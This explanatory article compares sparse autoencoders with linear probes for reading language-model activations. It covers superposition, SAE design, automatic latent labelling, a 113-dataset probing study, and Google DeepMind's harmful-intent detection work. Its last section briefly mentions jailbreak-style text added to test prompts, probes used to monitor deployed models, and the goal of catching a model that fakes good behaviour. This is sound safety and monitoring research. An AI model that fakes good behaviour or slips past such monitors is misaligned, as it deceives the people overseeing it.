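# Sparse autoencoders against simple probes, and their value for discovering unknown variables

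## What sparse autoencoders and linear probes do

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and linear probes are tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. An SAE is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another network, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few components from a very large set. People can often name a component, such as "Arabic script" or "citations in scientific papers", by looking at the texts that activate it. A linear probe is an older, simpler tool for reading the same activity. The researcher picks a concept, collects examples with and without it, and fits a classifier that separates the two groups with a flat boundary. In 2025 several groups found that probes beat SAEs at detecting concepts the researcher had picked in advance. Defenders of SAEs reply that the method is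 better suited to finding concepts nobody thought to look for.

### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model computes a vector of $d$ numbers at each layer, called the activation and written $x$ here. Some coordinates of this vector, or neurons, stand for one concept, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This makes the model much harder to interpret.

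The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out in detail. On this account, each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by its strength. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at *almost* right angles grows exponentially with $d$, so a network can store far more concepts than it has neurons. The drawback is that when one concept is active, others with overlapping directions look slightly active too. This interference stays low if concepts are rare, because they are seldom active at the same time.

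Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a small network to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. They warned that it was very unclear how far this applies to real networks. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, studied seven language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They found that early layers spread many concepts, such as the compound "social security", over combinations of polysemantic neurons, while some middle-layer neurons seemed to represent one broad concept each, such as whether the text is Python code. *Towards a mathematical theory of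 superposition* (2026) expresses the general idea as a chain of inequalities, with far fewer active concepts than neurons, far fewer neurons than concepts, and far fewer concepts than the patterns they can form together.

### The sparse autoencoder

If activations really are sums of a few directions from a long list, one can try to recover the list. An SAE does this with two steps of arithmetic. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, took as their starting point, the encoder turns the activation into $M$ latent strengths and the decoder turns the strengths back into an activation:

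$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry $z_i$ is the strength of one latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction. The full set of latents is the dictionary, and $M$ is its width, usually much larger than $d$. The output $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise

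$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent strengths multiplied by $\lambda$, and it pushes most of them to zero.

Researchers want a small L0, the number of latents that are not zero for a given activation, and the L1 penalty is only a stand-in for it. The penalty also shrinks the strengths of the latents that stay active. For example, if the activation is (3,0), the only latent has the fixed direction (1,0), and $\lambda = 1$, then the strength that minimises $(3-z)^2 + z$ is 2.5. The reconstruction is therefore (2.5,0), even though the dictionary contains exactly the right direction. Gao and colleagues avoided this shrinkage with the TopK rule, which goes back to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). The encoder keeps the $K$ largest strengths and sets the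 rest to zero, so the loss no longer needs an L1 term and the researcher sets L0 directly by choosing $K$. A third design, JumpReLU, sets a latent to zero unless its strength exceeds a learned threshold. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily have more working latents, because latents can die, meaning they stop activating on any input. In their experiments, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. With countermeasures, 7% died in the largest dictionary.

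When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activation in GPT-4, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget. The same SAE scored 98.2% on an older measure, where 0% is the model's performance with the activation wiped out entirely. Wiping out the activation does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately without explaining them. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own entry, but it would explain nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four current designs accounted for about 71% of the variance in synthetic data but recovered only 7–9% of its true components.

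### Putting names to latents

Training produces numbered latents without descriptions. Nobody can read millions of latents by hand, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open pipeline for labelling them automatically, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a typical procedure in their 2025 research notes. They show a language model the texts that activate a latent most, some that activate it moderately, and some that do not activate it at all, and ask it to describe what activates the latent. To test the description, they give the language model new texts and have it estimate, from the description alone, how strongly each would activate the latent. The score is the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values.

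*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a cost of about $50 for 540 latents, including $45 for scoring. At the same rate, a dictionary of 16 million latents would cost roughly $1.5 million.

A latent's label can be too broad and still score well. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every use of "stop" scored highly. *SAGE* (2025) notes that many latents still respond to several distinct patterns, so some have no single correct label. A dictionary's average label score can also mislead. Smith and colleagues imagine a dictionary in which most latents detect particular word pairs and the few others, which are uninterpretable, do all the reconstruction. Its average score would be very high, so they recommend weighting each latent's score by how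 often it activates.

### The linear probe and the SAE probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes as a kind of thermometer: an instrument that takes a reading at some layer and leaves the network as it was. For a yes-or-no concept the usual probe is logistic regression,

$$p(y = 1 \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

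where $y$ is the label, $w$ holds one weight per coordinate of the activation, and training picks $w$ and $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The optimisation problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

Only the labelled examples define a probe's target, so a careless dataset produces a probe for something else. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. It may detect political content of any kind if the negative examples are names of people in other professions, or people in general if the negative examples are random tokens.

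An SAE probe is the same classifier with different inputs: it reads latent strengths instead of raw coordinates. A k-sparse probe may give non-zero weight to at most $k$ of its inputs, a restriction that Gurnee and colleagues first applied to neurons in order to locate concepts. (This $k$ limits what the classifier may look at, and has nothing to do with the $K$ of the TopK rule, which limits how many latents are active on a token.) Nobody can try every subset of $k$ latents in a wide dictionary, so researchers use a shortcut. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, computed for each latent

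$$\Delta_i = \left| \bar{z}_i^{\,+} - \bar{z}_i^{\,-} \right|$$

the gap between its average strength on positive and on negative training examples. They kept the $k$ latents with the largest gaps and fitted a logistic regression to those, with $k = 16$ for probes a person can read and $k = 128$ for performance. The method doubles as a test of dictionaries: *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) explains that high accuracy at small $k$ indicates concepts that line up with few latents.

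The standard score for either kind of probe is AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose two positives score 0.9 and 0.4, and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.1. The positive scores higher in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC can be calculated without choosing a cut-off between yes and no.

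A probe needs labels for one target and returns one direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) stresses that SAE training needs only unlabelled activations. It returns a long list of directions that somebody then has to name. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Position* by comparing SAEs, which learn their concepts during training, with concept bottleneck models, networks whose designers fix the concepts beforehand. An SAE probe is a hybrid, because its dictionary is learned without labels but its classifier needs them. Any comparison between an SAE probe and a linear probe therefore requires a target that the researcher has already named.

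A linear probe can find information in a model's activations that a sparse autoencoder trained on the same activations doesn't capture in any single latent. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted the error in estimates of a particle's direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the paper's tests for that quantity.

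### Why a dictionary could help a classifier, and why it could hurt

The argument for SAE probes is that they should overfit less, meaning that they fit fewer accidental patterns in the training examples. A linear probe has a weight for every coordinate, often thousands. In $d$ dimensions, a flat boundary can separate $d + 1$ points in general position whatever their labels, even random ones, so a perfect fit to a few hundred examples proves little. A k-sparse probe with $k = 16$ has only 17 numbers to fit. If its 16 inputs are meaningful concepts, it also has fewer ways to fit quirks of the dataset, which is why Smith and colleagues at first expected such probes to work better on unfamiliar data. However, selecting the 16 latents can also cause overfitting. Kantamneni and colleagues chose theirs from dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million latents, and with only a handful of labelled examples,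 some irrelevant latents will have a large $\Delta_i$ by chance.

However, the reconstruction is only approximate and can lose information about a concept. Suppose the activation is (3,1) and the dictionary contains a single latent with direction (1,0). The latent's strength is 3, and the reconstruction is (3,0). This is a good copy by the usual measure, because the squared error is 1 and the original's squared length is 10, so the SAE has kept 90% of the squared length. But if a concept is present when the second coordinate is 1 and absent when it is −1, the reconstruction loses it. The activations (3,1) and (3,−1) both become (3,0), and the latent has the same value for both. A linear probe on the raw activation can separate them perfectly with weights (0,1). The training loss favors capturing large components of the activation, so an SAE can miss a concept that depends on a small one.

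Smith and colleagues measured this kind of loss on a real task, detecting harmful requests. They trained one linear probe on raw activations and another on an SAE's reconstructions. The probe trained on reconstructions did worse by 0.0018 on test examples like those in training and by 0.048 on out-of-distribution examples, which differ systematically from the training data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) also reports a gap on artificial data, where linear probes had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.974 and the best SAE had about 0.88.

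Peng and colleagues offer the information loss as a reason why SAEs trail probes at detecting known concepts. A theorem called the data-processing inequality gives the argument its exact form. The strengths $z$ are computed from $x$ alone, and $\hat{x}$ from $z$ alone, so for any label $y$

$$I(y; \hat{x}) \le I(y; z) \le I(y; x)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. No step can add information about the label. Peng and colleagues write that the reconstruction holds strictly less information than the original, which is fair as a description of the whole activation, but for a particular concept the loss may be zero. In the example above, a concept on the first coordinate survives intact.

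The inequality also limits only the best possible classifier, one that can take any shape and has unlimited data. Logistic regression on a few hundred examples has neither advantage. Alain and Bengio saw the difference in their first experiments. Each layer of an image classifier can hold no more information about the picture than the layer before it, yet in ResNet-50 the error of their probes fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. The later layers had put the information into a form that a linear probe could use.

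An SAE's encoder can do the same on a small scale. Suppose the two-dimensional dictionary has two latents, (1,0) and (−1,0), and a concept is present when the first coordinate is 3 or −3 and absent when it is 0. No single threshold on that coordinate separates the cases, so a linear classifier on the raw activation fails. The two latent strengths add up to 3 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, so a linear classifier on the latents succeeds, even though the dictionary discards the second coordinate.

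Only experiments can settle whether such gains outweigh the losses in a real model. Subhash and Josh, who share first authorship of the Kantamneni study, write in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that they expected the losses to dominate when labelled data is plentiful and balanced. They looked for an SAE advantage in settings where a dense probe is hard to learn, such as those with few examples, imbalanced classes or wrong labels.

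## Probing 113 datasets with and without sparse autoencoders

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for such an advantage on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Some were easy, such as detecting whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". Others would be hard for a person too, such as judging whether a newspaper headline ran on the front page. The rest included identifying spam, hate speech, happy tweets and logical entailment, and judging whether a New York location is in Manhattan. They presented the results in July 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

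Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, and JumpReLU SAEs that Google had released for it. For each text, the researchers recorded the activation at the last token, which can carry information about all the preceding text. They took this activation from layer 20, where the baselines did best on average.

They trained five kinds of baseline on the raw activations. Two were ordinary logistic regression and logistic regression on a compressed version of the activations (PCA regression). The other three could draw curved boundaries: nearest neighbours (which copies the labels of the most similar training examples), a collection of decision trees (XGBoost), and a small neural network. Each baseline had ten settings to choose from. Plain logistic regression most often had the highest test score.

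Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the latents with the largest gap $\Delta_i$ between positive and negative examples. In a preliminary run over all the SAEs at that layer, probes improved with higher L0 and with more latents, while dictionary width hardly mattered. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore took the SAEs with the largest L0 at three widths (about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents) and built probes with 16 and 128 latents from each. They acknowledge that they used test scores to make this choice, a small leak that should, if anything, inflate the SAE probes' measured performance.

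### The quiver of arrows

Somebody who trains several classifiers has to pick one before seeing how it does on new data. The usual way is to hold back some labelled examples for validation and pick the classifier with the best score on those. Kantamneni and colleagues built their main test around this choice and named it the "quiver of arrows", where each probing method is an arrow. They picked the best baseline by validation score and recorded its AUROC on the test set. Then they added the SAE probes to the candidates, picked again and recorded the new AUROC. If $B$ is the set of baselines, $S$ the set of SAE probes, $V$ the validation score and $T$ the test score, the gain from having SAEs is

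$$G = T(p^*_{B \cup S}) - T(p^*_{B}), \qquad p^*_{C} = \underset{p \in C}{\arg\max}\; V(p)$$

For example, suppose the best baseline scores 0.86 on validation and 0.85 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.88 and 0.83. The researcher picks the SAE probe, which scores 0.02 lower than the baseline on the test, so $G = -0.02$. If no SAE probe beats the baseline on validation, $G$ is zero.

Comparing the best SAE test score with the baseline's test score instead is misleading when there are many SAE probes. If one baseline and six SAE probes are equally good, and their test scores differ only by independent random noise, the best SAE score will beat the baseline's six times out of seven. Subhash and Josh write that they made this mistake themselves. SAE probes at first seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, but validation scores could not reliably identify the better method, so they concluded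 that the wins were probably due to chance.

The quiver test has its own bias, because adding six candidates gives six more chances for a probe to do well on validation by luck and then do worse on the test set. Kantamneni and colleagues recognise this, and they also compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression. The SAE probes scored lower on average in every condition tested, so the selection step doesn't explain the negative result.

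### Results in easy and hard conditions

In standard conditions, each probe had balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples. Validation selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and switching to it slightly lowered test performance overall on those tasks. $G$ is exactly zero on the other 99 tasks, so the average drop across all 113 was bound to be small.

The researchers had expected this result. They then made the training data worse in three ways:

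| Condition | What they varied | How they compared the methods |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver of arrows |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver of arrows |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

The label-noise tests did not use the quiver because the validation labels were also wrong, which made them unreliable for choosing a method. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any level of the three conditions. They performed best on some individual datasets, including some with noisy labels, but did worse as the share of wrong labels grew.

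With very few examples, most methods had perfect validation scores, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of the SAE probe. The quiver therefore came close to using SAEs by default on the smallest datasets. This brought no average gain, which counts against the idea that SAEs help most when labels are scarce. But because the choice was nearly automatic, the test provides little evidence about whether a researcher could identify the particular small datasets where an SAE would help.

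The fourth condition was covariate shift, which the researchers examined with eight out-of-distribution tests. Three translated the texts into another language, three changed the names of historical figures or replaced them with cartoon characters, and two used existing hard versions of a grammar task and an entailment task. Logistic regression generalised better than the SAE probe overall. Smith and colleagues likewise reported that SAEs underperformed on unfamiliar requests with harmful intent.

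A partial replication on Llama-3.1-8B used TopK SAEs instead of JumpReLU SAEs. SAE probes again failed to improve on the baselines in standard conditions or with scarce, imbalanced or mislabelled data, although they had a larger advantage on a few datasets than on any dataset in Gemma. The replication did not test covariate shift. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, using the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

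### The "living room" latent

In one of the translated tasks, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64. They then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages and measured the latent's activation on each version. It activated most strongly on the English phrase and not at all on the French one.

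The latent's automatic label was "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments". Nothing in the label suggests that the latent depends on English, so someone choosing latents by their labels would have expected it to work in French.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether SAE probes failed on shifted data because they relied on irrelevant latents. They took the eight highest-ranked latents for each of three tasks and asked o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, to rank them by how relevant their labels were to the task. If irrelevant latents were the problem, a probe that kept only the most relevant ones should generalise better. Cutting the probe from eight latents to one raised the AUROC by 0.024 on the living room task and by 0.052 on an entailment task. The third task, identifying whether a historical figure was a politician, needed all eight. Both gains were much smaller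 than the losses from the shift.

o1's ranking of the latents was unreliable. For the living room task, it ranked a latent labeled "objects and materials related to scientific experiments" last of the eight, yet that latent had the highest AUROC on the French sentences, at 0.648. The researchers did not establish why, but they suggest that either the label is poor or the French test set has a spurious pattern of its own.

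### Reading the whole text instead of the last token

These results seemed to conflict with earlier work at Anthropic. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They reported that probes on SAE features could match or slightly beat probes on raw activations, but asked readers to treat the findings like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

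Bricken and colleagues pooled information from the whole prompt instead of using only the last token. For each latent, max-pooling keeps its highest strength anywhere in the text. If a latent has strengths of 0, 7 and 0 on three tokens, its last-token value is 0 and its max-pooled value is 7, so the classifier can still detect a dangerous word in the middle of a prompt. With max-pooling, SAE probes beat raw activations on every synthetic dataset. On the dataset called "human", last-token probes did better. Bricken and colleagues suggest that max-pooling may overfit to synthetic text, because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt. They had also trained their SAEs on extra biology text, which improved the results on all but the "human" dataset.

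Kantamneni and colleagues offered two explanations for the disagreement. The first was that Bricken and colleagues had tested only one task, which might be one of the few that suit SAEs. The second was that Bricken and colleagues' baseline was too weak, because they had max-pooled the raw activations the same way as the latents. Max-pooling makes sense for latents, since each one is supposed to represent a concept, but much less sense for raw activations, where a concept is usually a direction across many coordinates. If one token has the activation (3,0) and another has (0,3), max-pooling gives (3,3), which describes neither token. It also discards large negative values.

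A fairer baseline would learn which tokens to read. Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe with two vectors, $q$ and $v$, that gives a text the score

$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_u e^{x_u \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The vector $v$ works like an ordinary linear probe, and $q$ sets how much weight each token gets. This method is called attention pooling, after the attention mechanism that language models use to combine information from different tokens. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that it might help both kinds of probe.

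SAE probes that read only the last token won on 2.2% of datasets. Max-pooled SAE probes won on 19.6% against last-token baselines. When both the SAE probes and the baselines could use either last-token or pooled versions, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. The paper describes a random sample of 60 datasets, but its results table lists 46, and the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The stronger baselines therefore removed five of the nine wins, though the counts are too small to give a precise win rate.

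Individual tasks show why the choice of tokens matters so much. These are AUROC scores from the same experiment, using a single SAE:

| Task | Linear probe, last token | SAE probe, last token | SAE probe, max-pooled | Linear probe, attention-pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy tweets | 0.787 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Location in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.745 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
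| Neither entailment nor contradiction | 0.856 | 0.807 | 0.742 | 0.844 |

The last column shows that most of the max-pooled SAE probe's improvement on the first three tasks came from reading more of the text, which a linear probe can do as well. Max-pooling made the SAE probe worse on the fourth task, where the model has to compare two sentences and the result is apparently easiest to read at the end of the text.

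An OpenAI study, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, was more favourable to SAEs. Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained an SAE with about 512,000 latents on GPT-4o and tested it on harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and film reviews. Max-pooled SAE probes generally beat last-token linear probes, except on film reviews when training data was scarce. Max-pooling the raw activations made the linear probes worse, as in the Kantamneni study. Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE probes when there is no compute for extra passes through the model. However, they did not test an attention-pooled linear probe, which doesn't need extra passes either.

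They also tested a strong alternative, a "prompted probe". They added a question to the end of the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and trained a linear probe on the model's activation just before it would answer. This probe needed the fewest labelled examples and matched the SAE probe when examples were plentiful, but it required running the model again on the question.

Evidence on unfamiliar text is mixed even with max-pooling. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic translated one of their datasets into several languages and encodings, and the SAE probe scored 0.96 against 0.90 for the probe on raw activations. Tillman and Mossing found the opposite when they trained on English and tested on other languages. In two of their four generalisation tests, SAE probes did worse than last-token linear probes, relative to how well each did on familiar text. Bricken and colleagues'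 result comes from one task and a dictionary trained on text rich in biology, so it can't support a general claim that latents carry over between languages.

Jack Gallifant and colleagues also reported in 2025 that SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related datasets. They pooled latents across tokens, used the whole dictionary and set each latent to 1 if it passed a threshold and 0 otherwise. Their neural baseline used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same threshold with max-pooled latents, performance fell. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of the field, cautions against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling, because the studies also use different classifiers and select latents differently.

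### Mislabelled sentences and final full stops

Another possible advantage of an SAE probe is that people can inspect it. Bricken and colleagues noticed that their classifier used a latent for academic formatting instructions, such as requests for 2,000 words and italic headings, as evidence that a prompt was harmless. The SAE had exposed a spurious correlation, because such instructions appeared mostly in harmless prompts in the synthetic training data but have nothing to do with biological weapons.

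Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar case in a dataset of texts by people and by GPT-3.5. A single latent separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82. Its automatic label included "statistical or numerical data", but the latent activated mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers checked the last token of every text and found that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space.

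Nanda, the senior author, then suggested a check on the baseline. The researchers ran the ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and listed the highest-scoring tokens, which were mostly punctuation. Researchers can therefore find a linear probe's shortcut by looking at what activates the probe.

The second discovery concerned CoLA, a well-known dataset of English sentences with labels for whether each is grammatical. One latent seemed to activate on ungrammatical sentences and had an AUROC of 0.76. Many of its apparent errors looked like labeling errors in the dataset. For example, CoLA labels "An example of these substances be tobacco" as grammatical. Logistic regression trained on the CoLA labels also flagged this sentence and others that were plainly wrong.

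To measure the problem, the researchers had three language models judge 1,000 random CoLA sentences and took the majority vote as the correct label. By this standard, 25% of the dataset's labels were wrong. An earlier check by human speakers had found 13% disagreement, so some of the 25% may be mistakes by the language models.

They then compared three classifiers: the single latent, an SAE probe with 128 latents, and logistic regression on raw activations. All three were about equally accurate against the corrected labels. But on the sentences whose original label was wrong, the single latent did best, followed by the 128-latent probe, and logistic regression did much worse than both. This is the only result in the paper where a single latent clearly beat the baseline.

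This is probably because a classifier built on one latent can learn almost none of the dataset's mistakes. A probe that reproduced the original labels perfectly would get every mislabelled sentence wrong, because those are the sentences where the labels and the majority vote disagree. But if two classifiers are equally accurate overall and one is 30 percentage points better on the mislabelled quarter, it must be 10 points worse on the other three quarters. The latent is therefore good for finding suspicious labels, but no better than logistic regression at judging grammar overall.

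The baselines reproduced both discoveries, but only after the researchers had used the SAE to learn what to look for. Subhash and Josh say using the SAE was considerably easier in practice because of tools such as Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up latents and their labels. They also doubt that the baseline check would have worked if the spurious cue had been only the second or third most important one. A linear probe combines all its cues into one direction, while an SAE probe lists them separately.

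That list is useful only if its labels are accurate. One latent separated three sets of news articles by topic with AUROCs of about 0.99, apparently by responding to the length of the text, but its label described mathematical and programming notation. Another identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". In such cases, the researcher still has to look at the texts, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with the full stops.

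### Whether a perfect dictionary would win

In the online discussion of Subhash and Josh's post, one reader argued that even an ideal SAE, with no reconstruction error and one latent for every concept the model represents, could do worse than a baseline. The model may have no single direction for "this headline ran on the front page", at layer 20 or anywhere else. Or the target may combine more concepts than a probe with 16 or 128 latents can use. In either case, a baseline can add up hundreds of weak clues. The reader concluded that the results provide little evidence about uses of SAEs where nobody knows in advance what to look for.

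The experiments give this argument some support. SAE probes improved on almost every dataset as they used more latents, usually gradually, as one would expect if most targets are spread over many latents. Using a single layer may also have hurt the SAE probes more than the baselines. One commenter accepted that point but doubted that testing more layers would change much. The SAE probes performed worse than the baselines whatever the reason, so the explanation doesn't matter to someone who needs a classifier.

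Synthetic data can separate the two possibilities because its designers know the true components and can use them as targets. A perfect dictionary would have exactly one latent for each target, so the gap that *SynthSAEBench* measured on such data must come largely from the SAEs themselves. In real models, a mismatch between the chosen targets and the true components may widen the gap.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) later found a smaller gap on real activations. It repeated a version of the task on eight text-classification datasets, and probes on SAE latents and on raw activations both scored 92.21. The paper also tested a slower method that searches for the best sparse combination of directions for each activation, whereas an SAE's encoder computes one in a single pass. The slower method scored 92.38, beating a TopK SAE on all eight datasets and raw activations on six. This suggests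 that the SAE's weaker performance comes partly from its fast encoder, but the slower method's average lead over a linear probe on raw activations was only about 0.2 percentage points.

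## Detecting harmful intent at Google DeepMind, and the decision that followed

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on 113 datasets, while Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested them on one safety task, recognising when a user wants a chatbot's help with something harmful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025 as informal research notes, and announced in the same post that the team would put less effort into SAE research. The two studies are not fully independent. They share two authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, and both mainly used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, although the DeepMind team used the chat-tuned version.

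Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model to check an SAE's dictionary against, so Smith and colleagues wanted a practical test. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as catching a model that fakes good behaviour, they should already enable something that was hard to do without them. They looked for a task that other people cared about, had an objective score, and seemed to favour SAEs.

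### Harmful requests and harmless lookalikes

The label in this task describes what the user wants, regardless of how the model responds, so a request counts as harmful even if its wording tricks the model into helping. For training, the researchers took harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. For the out-of-distribution set, they used a second benchmark of harmful requests, a collection of toxic-sounding prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and internal chat data.

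They then altered many of the prompts. Some harmful requests now included text of the kind people use to get around a model's safety training. Other prompts kept the alarming text but asked the model to do something innocuous with it, such as counting its words. A classifier that only reacts to alarming words would get these wrong. The out-of-distribution set used kinds of alteration that did not appear in training, and where the alterations varied in strength, the researchers trained on the weaker ones. This gave them 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

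Smith and colleagues predicted that a sparse SAE probe would overfit less than a linear probe and so beat it on unfamiliar examples. They assumed harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and that each concept has its own latent or small cluster of latents. They expected no SAE advantage on familiar examples.

Google's existing SAEs for the chat model were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not on the model's own replies in conversations. To make the comparison fairer to SAEs, the team also tried training new ones from scratch on conversations and fine-tuning the existing ones on the same kind of data. Both approaches improved the probes by about the same amount, so the team used fine-tuning, which was faster. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

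### A near-perfect linear probe

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. Nanda's team had not expected a simple classifier to do so well on something as complex as intent, and in their post they recommend linear probes as a low-compute way to monitor deployed models for unsafe behaviour.

Single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training data. The best single latent from a fine-tuned SAE sometimes came close to the linear probe on unfamiliar examples, but none matched it. The researchers then built probes with 2 to 50 latents. They chose the latents either by the gap $\Delta_i$ or with a regression that pushes most weights to zero, and the two methods gave similar results.

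The post is inconsistent about how many latents a good probe needs. According to its summary, about 20 were enough to fit the training set, but according to the body, five or more largely closed the gap to the linear probe. Both can be true if the first five latents provide most of the improvement and the next fifteen add a little, but the post defines neither threshold. The summary also calls the sparse probes "distinctly worse" on unfamiliar data, while the body describes a small remaining gap. Either way, sparse probes were nearly perfect on familiar examples but lost more performance than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of the prediction. Fine-tuning on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

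Linear probes on SAE reconstructions also did worse than linear probes on raw activations, by these amounts:

| SAE | Training | Test | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The summary and the body differ here too, with "significantly" worse in one and "slightly" worse in the other. "Significantly" fits the last column, and "slightly" fits the other two. If the losses are in AUROC, like the other results, 0.048 is large for this task, because the probe on raw activations ranks about one positive-negative pair in 1,000 in the wrong order, and the probe on reconstructions about one in 20. Fine-tuning recovered only a fifth of that loss.

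The linear probe scored 0.999, so no SAE probe could have beaten it by a noticeable margin. The experiment showed that the SAE probes did worse, but it could not show how they compare where linear probes generalise badly. Smith and colleagues say they can't extrapolate with confidence to every out-of-distribution setting. They also suspect that their data was too noisy to distinguish the fine-tuning variants.

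Pooling mattered less here than in Anthropic's study of prompts about biological weapons. Max-pooling was only slightly better than probing just the token that marks the end of the user's message. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model collects information about the request at that token, so a probe that reads it alone misses little.

### The question-mark latent

In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers found that only Alpaca contained questions, since every harmful example was an instruction. A classifier could therefore score well by treating a question mark as evidence that a prompt was harmless, but it would then misjudge harmful questions. Other formatting differences, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket, also revealed the source. The team standardised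 the formatting to remove these cues before running the main experiments.

Smith and colleagues write that without the cleaning, the linear probe would presumably have learned the same shortcuts and done worse on unfamiliar data. If so, the SAE contributed to the linear probe's score of 0.999, but the size of that contribution is unknown because the post gives no score for a linear probe trained on the uncleaned prompts.

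SAE probes can also rely on such shortcuts. The question-mark latent was among the best at separating the two classes, so a sparse probe would have used it without human intervention. The SAE helped because a person read the list of latents and noticed one that should have been irrelevant to harmful intent.

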